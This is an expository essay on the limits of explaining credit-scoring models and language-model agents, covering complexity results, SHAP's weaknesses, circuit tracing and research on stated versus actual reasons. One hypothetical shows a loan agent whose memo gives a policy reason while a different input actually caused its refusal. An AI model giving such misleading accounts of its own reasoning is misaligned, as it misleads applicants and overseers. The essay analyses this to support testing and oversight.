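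Another of his theorems does concern average error. Under this theorem, practically no model that behaves like a random table has an explanation with an average error below ¼ unless the explanation is nearly as long as the table. This is too strong, because an explanation could store the correct answers for 60% of the applications and give whichever answer is more common among the rest. It would be wrong for at most 20% of all applications and need only about 60% as many bits as the table. The calculation in the proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, or 189,000 bits for the form with twenty questions. The result is still substantial, since 189,000 bits is a long explanation. But a credit model that behaved like a random table would be useless for predicting who will repay, so the result has little bearing on models that a bank would want to use.

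*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on Rao's paper in an AI assurance newsletter, points out that a simpler explanation could still match a model on every input that occurs in practice. A model that reads retinal scans, for example, might behave oddly only for physically impossible combinations of measurements, which no clinic will ever record. The essay warns that a new group of patients or a new sensor can bring in cases where the explanation fails, and that an adversary may look for such cases deliberately. A bank would have the same problem if a recession changed who applied for loans, so it would need to keep checking its explanation against the model.

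### Many inputs and small neighbourhoods

Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially longer with the number of inputs, and applies this to credit decisions. He considers smooth models, in which two applications a distance *r* apart differ in score by at most *L* × *r*, where *L* is a constant. The range of possible applications can be divided into small cells, with one score recorded for each. Dividing each of twenty inputs into ten parts gives 10²⁰ cells, too many to list.

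This shows that a table of that size would be enough, but not that an explanation has to be that long. A scorecard with twenty lines is also smooth, and twenty weights describe it exactly. Rao adds a lower limit, which he takes to confirm that the exponential growth is unavoidable. But solving for the length of the explanation gives only about *d* × log₂(*L*/δ) bits for *d* inputs, which grows in proportion to *d* rather than exponentially. With twenty inputs and *L*/δ = 10, that is about 66 bits. There are so many smooth functions that some need exponentially long descriptions, but neither limit shows that a trained credit model is one of them.

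His upper limit is more useful when real data vary less than the form allows. If a model has 1,000 inputs but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 rather than 1,000. Income, rent and savings tend to rise and fall together, so a bank's applications probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible applications.

An explanation can also be local, meaning that it has to match the model only near one application. Rao argues correctly that the best local explanation can't have a larger worst-case error than the best global one of the same complexity, because an explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near that application. He also makes the stronger claim that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is now the radius of the neighbourhood. He presents this as a reason why methods such as SHAP,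 which score the inputs to a single decision, can be more tractable than global explanations.

The proof omits most of the bits that the explanation would need. If *Lr* is no more than δ, the score hardly changes within the neighbourhood, and a single number is accurate enough. Rao divides a larger neighbourhood into small regions and describes a program that finds the right region and returns its score. He counts the bits needed to specify *L*, *r* and δ, but not the scores. Suppose *L* is 2 and δ is 0.05. A single score then covers a radius of 0.025. A radius of 0.05 needs on the order of 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, and the program has to store a score for each or include a model that can calculate them. The proof of the logarithmic limit is therefore valid only when a single score is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood.

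### "For this applicant, refuse"

If the neighbourhood contains only the applicant herself, the explanation "for this applicant, refuse" takes one bit and is completely faithful, because the network did refuse her. However, it is useless because it only repeats the decision she already knew.

A useful explanation also has to cover nearby cases, because the applicant wants to know what would have changed the result. It can still be short. On a form with twenty yes-or-no questions, 20 applications differ from hers in one answer and 190 differ in two. With her own, that makes 211 results, which fit in 211 bits, or about 27 characters of ordinary text. The bank can find them by running the network 211 times. Adding every combination of three changes brings the total to 1,351. If the only ones of these changes that lead to approval are those that remove the missed payment, the bank can say so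 accurately in one sentence.

Income and rent can take many values, so the bank would have to look for thresholds instead, such as the lowest income at which the network would have approved her. It can check a stated threshold by running the network on values just above and below it, though that would not reveal a second threshold further away.

The right size for the neighbourhood depends on what she intends to do. Suppose the bank tells her that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. This is true of her application with that one entry changed. If she reapplies next year, she will also be older and have been in her job longer, and the network may respond differently to all these changes together. For its letter to be useful as advice, the bank has to test the applications she could realistically make later.

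### An inequality for AI that gives varied answers

Rao's theorem is about models that always give the same output for the same input. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (May 2026), by the mathematicians Atsushi Suzuki and Jing Wang, also covers systems that choose their outputs partly at random, as most language models do. The main result is an inequality that holds for every input *x* and output *y*:

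−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

- *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the system gives output *y* for input *x*. If *y* is the output that people want, −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) measures how badly the system performs. It is zero if the system is certain to produce *y*, and rises by one bit each time the probability halves.
- ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, at 7 bits for each character of plain English text. The explanation must be completely faithful for this input, so that a fixed interpreting program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes.
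- *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. This is a form of Kolmogorov complexity.
- *c* is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. In the proof it is negative.

The proof works by turning the explanation into part of a program:

1. The interpreting program reads the explanation and calculates the probability of every output.
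2. A standard coding method uses these probabilities to give each output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. The code for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits.
3. The explanation and the code together are enough for a computer to reproduce *y* from *x*. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) pays for marking where the explanation ends, and *c* covers the interpreter and the decoder.
4. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that can do this, so it cannot be greater than the total.

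Suzuki and Wang then average over the system's tasks. In a complex environment, the outputs that people want are hard to produce from the inputs, so the average of *C*(*y*|*x*) is large. If the system performs well, it finds those outputs likely, so the first term is small. The explanation then has to be long, and people cannot understand an explanation that is too long to read. A complex environment, good performance, an understandable explanation and complete faithfulness therefore cannot all occur together. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

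An explanation must at least be short enough to read, so proving that it is too long is enough to rule it out, without defining what makes an explanation understandable. A person reading at normal speed without stopping could get through an estimated 4 billion bits of text in a year. Reading a language model with seven billion weights of 8 bits each would take about 14 years, while the small network's 116,832 bits would take about a quarter of an hour. A person might even memorise that many bits, since the world record for memorising digits of π comes to about 233,000 bits. By this measure the network is short enough to be its own explanation, but no applicant would accept it as one.

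The environment's complexity is as hard to calculate as any other Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they can only hypothesize that everyday language tasks are complex in this sense. They base the hypothesis on the fact that nobody could get a computer to generate good text until large models arrived.

### One bit and two pages

For the loan network, *y* is either "approve" or "refuse". A program that prints "refuse" is very short, however complicated the application or the network. *C*(*y*|*x*) therefore never exceeds a small constant, and since *c* is negative, the right-hand side may well be below zero. The inequality then holds for any explanation. Using the risk score as the output makes little difference, because a program can contain the score. A 32-bit score could require an explanation about five characters long, roughly the length of "0.61".

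When the output is long, the inequality can rule out a completely faithful one-line explanation. Suppose the bank wants its agent to write a particular two-page memo of 6,000 characters, and the shortest program that produces it from the applicant's documents is 6,000 bits long. If the agent gives that memo a probability of 2^−2,000, the first term is 2,000 bits, so the other terms on the left must add up to at least 4,000 bits, apart from the constant. The explanation must then be at least about 3,976 bits, or some 570 characters, though *c* lowers this figure further.

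The limit disappears if the agent assigns the memo a lower probability. At a probability of 2^−6,000, the first term alone satisfies the inequality. Even a very good system may assign a probability this low if many memos are equally acceptable, because then it should not favour any one of them. The length of an output therefore matters only to the extent that the system can predict the output better than a short program could. Suzuki and Wang note that if they replace *C*(*y*|*x*) with entropy, which measures only randomness, the inequality no longer implies anything about the explanation's length.

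A program can always contain the memo word for word, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is never much more than the length of the memo. The inequality therefore can't rule out an explanation about as long as the memo, which at two pages is short enough for people to read. If the agent always produces the same memo from the same documents, the memo is even a completely faithful explanation under the definition, because it specifies the one output with probability 1. But it is no more helpful than "for this applicant, refuse". If the agent chooses its words at random, a completely faithful explanation has to give the probability of every memo it might have written. That probably takes far more than two pages, though the inequality does not prove it.

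Explanations of the mechanism face much stricter limits. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can treat a system's internal states as part of its output. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers of 16 bits for every token. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the internal states amount to about 4.2 billion bits, which would take just over a year to read without a break. The inequality could require an explanation of up to roughly that length. The requirement may be lower, since the numbers may follow patterns that allow a shorter description.

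A global explanation of the loan network has to cover every decision, so it can be long even though each decision takes only one bit. One can treat all 1,048,576 possible applications as a single input and the decisions on them as a single output. Describing that output takes about 11,500 bits for the model with 1,000 random exceptions. The model produces it with certainty, so the first term is zero, and a complete explanation has to be about 1,600 characters long, less the constant. This agrees with Rao's theorem. The results in the two papers limit what a bank can say about its whole model far more than what it can say about one refusal.

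### Whether the law demands the impossible

To get from these theorems to the conclusion that the law asks for something impossible, one needs five premises:

1. The law requires an explanation that people can understand.
2. It requires the explanation to be faithful.
3. A faithful explanation must match the model on every possible input.
4. The model is more complex than any explanation that people can understand.
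5. An explanation simpler than the model differs from it on at least one input.

Rao has proved that an explanation simpler than the model differs from it on at least one input. The loan agent's language model is plausibly too complex for anyone to understand fully, and it is uncertain whether the small network is too. European data protection law and American lending law both require reasons that people can understand and that describe what actually happened. Neither requires the explanation to match the model on every input, so the argument fails.

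A letter to the applicant can be incomplete without being false. In both papers, an explanation has to do more than answer her question. Rao's must give an output for every application, so it cannot leave a case open, and Suzuki and Wang's must determine the probability of every output. Suppose the bank writes that it refused the loan because of a missed payment and would otherwise have approved it. That statement is true if the network gives those two results for her, and no theorem about other applicants can make it false, because it makes no claim about them. Such a letter can be enough, since the Court of Justice of the European Union did not call for an exhaustive explanation and Regulation B requires only the principal reasons.

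Rao thinks several rules may be contradictory, including Article 13 of the AI Act, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 (since replaced), the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles for AI in finance, and guidance on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As he describes them, each calls for an understandable explanation and an accurate system. An accurate system makes good credit decisions or diagnoses, but the error in his theorems is the difference between the explanation and the system, whether or not the system is right. By his own reasoning, regulators can have powerful models and understandable explanations if they tolerate some explanation error, and he quotes no provision that forbids such error. He does show that a sufficiently complex model could not satisfy a rule requiring "full explainability", but he quotes no rule that uses those words.

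*The Explainability Trilemma* also argues that major frameworks assume powerful systems can give explanations that are both faithful and comprehensible, but its examples do not show that any framework requires complete faithfulness. Article 13 calls for a system to be "sufficiently transparent", which is a matter of degree. The British Ministry of Defence wants the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs. Guidance on medical devices from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts asks manufacturers to communicate how a model reaches its outputs "when this information is available and easily understood". The essay's criticism that none of these texts helps an organisation decide how much error is acceptable is more convincing. The essay recommends recording which inputs an explanation is meant to cover, how large its errors are, and what people will use it for.

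Rao similarly suggests that regulators set requirements for each purpose, specifying the relevant inputs, the acceptable kind of explanation and the largest tolerable error. A duty to explain one refusal fits this scheme easily, because the relevant inputs are the applicant's own entries and some realistic changes to them.

The theorems apply more directly when a supervisor wants a summary of a whole model. If the bank uses a ten-line description of a complex network to predict every decision, some predictions will be wrong. The supervisor could instead ask for a summary that matches the network on 99% of the previous year's applications. If the bank draws 1,000 of those applications at random and the summary matches the network on all of them, the summary's error rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. A bank that has found such a summary can show this with a simple test. Failing to find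 one does not show that none exists, because the bank may not have searched well enough.

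## Explanations that are costly to find or not unique

Even when a short, accurate explanation of a refusal exists, the bank may have to search a huge number of candidates to find it, or may find several that are equally correct. Neither problem involves lost information, because the bank still has the network and the applicant's entries and can run the network as often as it likes.

### The smallest set of entries that guarantees a refusal

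A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of entries that guarantees the result whatever the other entries are. Suppose a scorecard has four yes-or-no lines. A clean payment record earns 10 points, savings earn 6, a loan below €10,000 earns 5 and two years in the job earn 4. The pass mark is 17. The applicant has savings but fails the other three lines, so she scores 6.

Her missed payment is a sufficient reason by itself, because the other three lines are worth only 15 points together. Her large loan and short time in the job are not sufficient separately, but together they are, because the other two lines are worth only 16 points. Both reasons are minimal, since nothing can be left out of them, but the missed payment is the smallest reason.

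Even without the missed payment, she would have scored 16, one point short of passing. She would have to change two entries to reverse the refusal, for example her payment record and her time in the job. A letter that named only the missed payment would be accurate about what guaranteed the refusal, but she might wrongly conclude that a clean record would get her the loan.

On any scorecard, a clerk can find the smallest sufficient reason for a rejection by listing the lines where the applicant lost points, from largest loss to smallest, and working down the list until even full points on the remaining lines would not bring the total up to the pass mark. This takes little longer than adding up the score.

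### How hard the search is for different models

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard it is to answer such questions for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs: linear models, which work like the scorecard; decision diagrams, which are a general form of decision tree; and neural networks with the same basic design as the bank's.

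| Question about a refusal | Scorecard | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular entries guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of entries that guarantees it? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applications with these entries would pass? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

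"Fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are even harder.

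In a decision tree, a set of entries guarantees a refusal only if it blocks every path that ends in approval. A computer can easily check a given set by going through the paths one by one. But one entry may block several paths, and finding the fewest entries that block all of them is a classic hard problem. A neural network has no list of paths to go through, so even checking one set can mean searching every combination of values for the other entries to find one that leads to approval.

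According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a computer can quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree, one from which nothing can be left out, even though finding the smallest is hard. If the set of entries only has to make the refusal very likely rather than certain, finding a minimal set is hard even for trees. One difficulty is that fixing another entry can make a refusal less likely, so removing entries one at a time may miss a smaller set.

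### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

These results describe the worst case as models grow. They imply that no known method is fast for every network of every size, but not that any particular network is difficult. If the bank's small network had twenty yes-or-no inputs, running it on all 1,048,576 possible applications would take about 3.7 billion multiplications. Testing every set of entries against the results would take at most another 3.5 billion look-ups. An ordinary computer could do both in minutes and find the smallest sufficient reason with certainty.

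Each additional entry triples the number of look-ups this crude search needs. With forty entries, it would need about 12 billion billion, which would take nearly 400 years at a billion a second. A better method might still succeed, since a trained network usually has regularities that a search can exploit.

Scorecards also have a hard case, since counting the applications that would pass is #P-complete. The counting becomes difficult only when there are many lines and the points are very long numbers, which no bank would use. With ten lines and small whole numbers of points, a computer can add one line at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total.

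A bank may not need the smallest reason. It can start with all the applicant's entries fixed and free them one at a time, fixing an entry again if the refusal is no longer guaranteed. For the small network, this takes twenty checks and produces a minimal reason. Which reason it produces depends on the order in which the entries are freed. On the four-line scorecard, freeing the missed payment first gives the large loan and the short time in the job as the reason, while freeing the loan first gives the missed payment.

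The language-model agent has too many possible inputs to check them all. The bank could treat each of ten documents as one input and rerun the agent on all 1,024 combinations of keeping and removing them. That would show how the agent behaves when a bank statement is missing, but not what it would have done if the statement had been different.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Banks can also use a post-hoc method that gives each input a share of the score. One of the most common is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. It takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, such as past applicants, and divides it among her entries.

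Suppose a network uses only two inputs, payment record and time in the job. The average risk score is 0.30, and hers is 0.61. If the bank fixes her missed payment and averages over other people's time in the job, the score is 0.50. If it fixes only her time in the job, the score is 0.35. The two entries can now be added in either order:

- With the missed payment first, it adds 0.20 (from 0.30 to 0.50) and her time in the job adds 0.11 (from 0.50 to 0.61).
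- With her time in the job first, it adds 0.05 (from 0.30 to 0.35) and the missed payment adds 0.26 (from 0.35 to 0.61).

SHAP averages over both orders, which gives 0.23 for the missed payment and 0.08 for the time in the job. These add up to the whole difference of 0.31. With twenty inputs there are over a million sets of entries to average over, so software usually uses a sample.

For a scorecard, the SHAP value of each line is the applicant's points minus the reference group's average. This is the comparison with all applicants that the official interpretation of Regulation B allows, so her shortfalls of 6, 1 and 4 points in that comparison give SHAP values of −6, −1 and −4.

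### What an attribution does not reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an applicant's income added 0.11 to her risk score, it does not follow that a higher income would lower the score. The result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the score and the average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

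Even a model whose only input is income shows the problem. Suppose past applicants were split equally among four incomes, a new applicant earns €30,000, and the bank approves applicants who score below 0.5.

| Income | Risk score, network A | Risk score, network B |
|---|---|---|
| €25,000 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| €30,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| €35,000 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| €60,000 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

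Both networks give her income a share of 0.61 − 0.50 = 0.11. Under network A she would get the loan if she earned €5,000 more, and under network B if she earned €5,000 less. She cannot tell from the share of 0.11 which network she is dealing with. If two networks had different averages, changing the scores for distant incomes such as €60,000 could make the averages equal without changing the scores near her income.

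The general proof uses the same idea and makes two assumptions. First, the reference group includes some people whose value for the input lies outside the range that interests the applicant. Second, the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any share, so a test based only on the share cannot guarantee better results than a coin toss. A positive share does not show that raising an entry would raise the score, and a share of zero does not show that the entry makes no difference.

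This too is a worst-case result, and attributions are reliable for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on eight public datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested whether the attributions showed which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

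*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves that attribution to groups of inputs can succeed where attribution to single inputs fails. In a loan decision, for example, income, rent and savings might receive one combined share of the attribution.

A SHAP value can still correctly describe how the applicant's score differs from the average, but it doesn't show how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is the question the Court of Justice raised.

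### Testing the change itself

The bank can answer that question by changing the entry and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs are enough to detect whether an input matters. They assume a limit *L* on how quickly the output can change. If the test looks for a change of at least ε when the input moves by up to δ, then *n* random trials will find it with a probability of at least

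1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

The test never reports an effect that does not exist. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials on one input have a 92% chance of success. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The small network could do these in about a second, but running the loan agent that many times would be expensive.

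Direct testing works because it measures the behaviour in question, while an attribution combines that behaviour with a lot of irrelevant behaviour into one number. However, the person asking must specify which changes matter, and the test would be useless if the bank didn't run it on the same version of the network that refused her.

### Tracing the mechanism of a language model

Reruns show what a model does when its input changes, without showing how it does it. The most developed attempt to trace the internal steps for a single prompt is the attribution graph, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

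1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate parts of the language model's layers. It is built from millions of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. They substitute it for those parts, which produces a "replacement model".
3. For one prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. They also add "error nodes" that make up for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so the outputs match exactly.
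4. They draw a graph of how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, then remove the least important parts. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and typically 80% of the behaviour explained.
5. They suppress or activate features in the original model to see whether it reacts as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. It also shows a more direct route from Dallas to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the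 intermediate step was real, and much stronger evidence than the model's written account of its reasoning would be.

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested a smaller model with 18 layers and found that the replacement model without error nodes predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. They had left out the easiest cases, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text.

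### How much of the computation a graph covers

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the exact match in a finished graph is weak evidence of its quality, because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. Researchers therefore use two scores. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from sources other than error nodes, with more weight for important nodes. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. If errors supplied 10% of the influence at each of five steps, only about 59% of the influence on the output would come through paths free of error nodes.

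Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example graph. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which lets the number of active features vary between layers, reports average scores of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts. By the replacement score, the stricter of the two, about 38% of the influence still passes through something unexplained. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement model that agrees with the original, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, on 98.7% of tokens. That test used the paper's own task prompts, so the result is not comparable with Anthropic's 50%.

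These scores leave out how the model chose its attention patterns, so a graph explains a smaller share of the whole computation than they suggest, and nobody has a reliable figure for that share. The gap can be serious. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had internally marked B as correct, but not how it had worked that out. A graph for the loan agent might similarly trace "refuse" to a line in a bank statement without showing why the agent singled out that line.

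Researchers have begun to fill this gap. A later Anthropic update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its interpretability site, extends the graphs to explain attention patterns. Work from 2026 on the same site breaks down the attention between two words into contributions from pairs of features, which helps to explain, for example, how one part of a model matches "aunt" with "uncle". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, using a Fudan University team's replacement for both attention and the other layers.

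A bank could try the method on a model with public weights, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) makes it available for several, but it would have to keep the tool up to date with the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a model and traced the edited model with a transcoder trained on the old version. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, and further training of the transcoder on general text did not restore the score. A provider's update could therefore make tracing less reliable for the behaviour it changed, while graphs for other prompts looked as good as before.

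### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfect tracing tool might not produce a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to test explanations exhaustively. One had two inner layers of three units each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A bank might use this rule to flag an application when the form and the credit bureau disagree about whether the applicant has a mortgage.

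Suppose a network raises a flag when exactly one of two sources, the form and the bureau, reports a mortgage. It could check that at least one source reports a mortgage and that they don't both report one. Or it could look separately for "form yes, bureau no" and "form no, bureau yes", and raise the flag if it finds either. Both methods always produce the same flags, but their intermediate steps are different.

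Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also searched the network for two candidate procedures and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

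The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network. The median network had 38 when each inner layer had two units and 910,000 when each had five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

The totals overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one redundant unit count as separate explanations. But some of the explanations describe different procedures, and the researchers could not choose between them by collecting more records, because they already had every weight and activation.

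Exhaustive searches are impossible in large models, and Méloux and colleagues cite proofs by Federico Adolfi and others that finding circuits is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use approximate methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that requires computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it examines in the model. A fast method can find a circuit without showing that it is the only one.

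Evidence is growing that language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found circuits with almost no parts in common that could each perform the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may handle different examples of one task in different ways, so a single circuit found from many loan files might blend several mechanisms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If that holds for credit decisions, the borderline refusals that applicants are most likely to dispute would also have the most competing explanations.

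Researchers disagree about how much alternative explanations matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that circuits with different structures did the same job and were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and traced the effects on a statement for a regulator. Its circuits were not interchangeable, so two competent analysts could file different accounts of the same model.

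### Whether a regulator needs the one true account

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts a model's behaviour and helps people control it. They compare this with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

This answers the applicant's question well. If the bank flagged her application because the bureau wrongly recorded a mortgage, she wants to know whether correcting the record would remove the flag. Both procedures give the same answer, and a test run can confirm it. A regulator asking for the main reasons for a decision can therefore accept any account that correctly predicts the results of the relevant changes.

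The bank needs more from the explanation if it wants to repair the network. Suppose an engineer finds a circuit that uses postcodes as a stand-in for nationality and removes it. If another circuit does the same thing, the decisions may hardly change. She could not have foreseen this from an explanation that only predicted the effect of changing an applicant's entries, even if it did so perfectly, because she changed the network instead. A regulator who relies on such a repair should ask for tests of the repaired network, which can be run without knowing how many circuits there were.

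When a decision has more than one correct explanation, the bank can also abuse its choice of which one to give. If either a missed payment or the applicant's nationality alone would have guaranteed the refusal, a letter that mentions only the payment is true, and rerunning the network would not disprove it. Requiring the bank to give one correct reason cannot prevent this. The regulator would have to require the bank to commit in advance to a method of choosing reasons, and to test separately whether nationality can determine a result.

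## Stated reasons and actual causes, in people and in models

The loan agent's memo looks like both a justification, which gives grounds for accepting a decision, and a causal account of what produced it. The bank can check the justification against the facts and its own policy, but to check the causal account it has to change something and run the agent again.

Suppose the policy rules out loans to anyone who spends more than 40% of her income on existing debts. The applicant spends 45%, and the memo gives this as the reason for refusing her. The bank lowers the figure to 30% and reruns the agent several times, but the agent recommends refusal every time. The bank then restores the 45% and removes a news article about redundancies at her employer, and the agent recommends approval. The memo justifies the refusal correctly, because the policy required it, but is wrong about the cause. If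 she paid off a credit card to get below the limit and applied again, she would probably still be refused.

Now suppose the memo instead cites the redundancies reported in the article. Removing the article reverses the recommendation, so the memo is correct about the cause. But the article is about a different company with the same name, so it doesn't justify the recommendation, and she should win an appeal.

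### Whether a good justification is enough

Some scholars think a decision-maker owes people only a justification. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) discusses a 2021 essay by Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank may give any legitimate reason consistent with the data, even if it refused the applicant for a different one. The paper also discusses the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, who distinguishes motivating reasons, which explain an action, from normative reasons, which justify it. She argues that the law rarely requires judges to state the reasons that really moved them.

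Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. That may be a proper ground in each case, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. A bank could do the same by enforcing its 40% limit only against foreigners. Each letter would contain a good justification, and nobody could find the discrimination by reading the letters one at a time. This is a strong argument for wanting to know the actual cause of a decision as well as the stated reason.

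They are less convincing about post-hoc explanations, which they call "insincere-by-design". They mainly criticize SHAP and LIME. LIME imitates a complex model near one case with a simple formula. In their invented example, a law school uses a neural network to select students by their admission test score and college grades. An applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the simple formula that she needs an average grade of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. The example shows that a simplified model can mislead people who are far from the cases it fits well, but not that every explanation computed afterwards is false. If the law school reran the network with a grade of 3.4 and it admitted her, reporting that result would also be a post-hoc explanation, and it would be true.

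Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) also argues that a simplified explanation can be true. A driver can say that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal, even though this leaves out nearly all the physics. An explanation goes wrong when it omits a detail that affects which change would have altered the outcome.

### What people can report about their own decisions

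If the bank returned to human loan officers, it could ask them why they refused someone. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which psychologists knew what had influenced people's behaviour because they had arranged it. In one, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed were their own heartbeats. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, apparently because they had inferred that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when asked how frightened they were of snakes, the two groups gave similar answers.

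In 21 of the 31 studies listed, the groups behaved differently but did not report significantly different feelings or motives. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one.

In the article's best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

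Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their actions with a general theory of what causes such actions, rather than by observing their own thinking. These explanations are accurate when the real influence was noticeable and plausible as a cause. A loan officer who refused someone over a missed payment would therefore probably report the reason correctly, but an officer who was put off by an applicant's clothes might also cite a missed payment and believe that it was the reason.

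The choice-blindness experiments tested whether people would defend a decision they had not made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

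Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when later reports of suspicion are included. Most of the others explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. One said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had actually picked wore none. The earrings cannot have caused his choice, so he must have made up the reason afterwards.

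Critics dispute how much follows from such results. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) contends that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection concerns the process of deciding, while the position of the stockings was a psychological cause of that process, so failing to report it does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. This argument may defend introspection, but it does not help the loan applicant, who wants to know what caused the decision.

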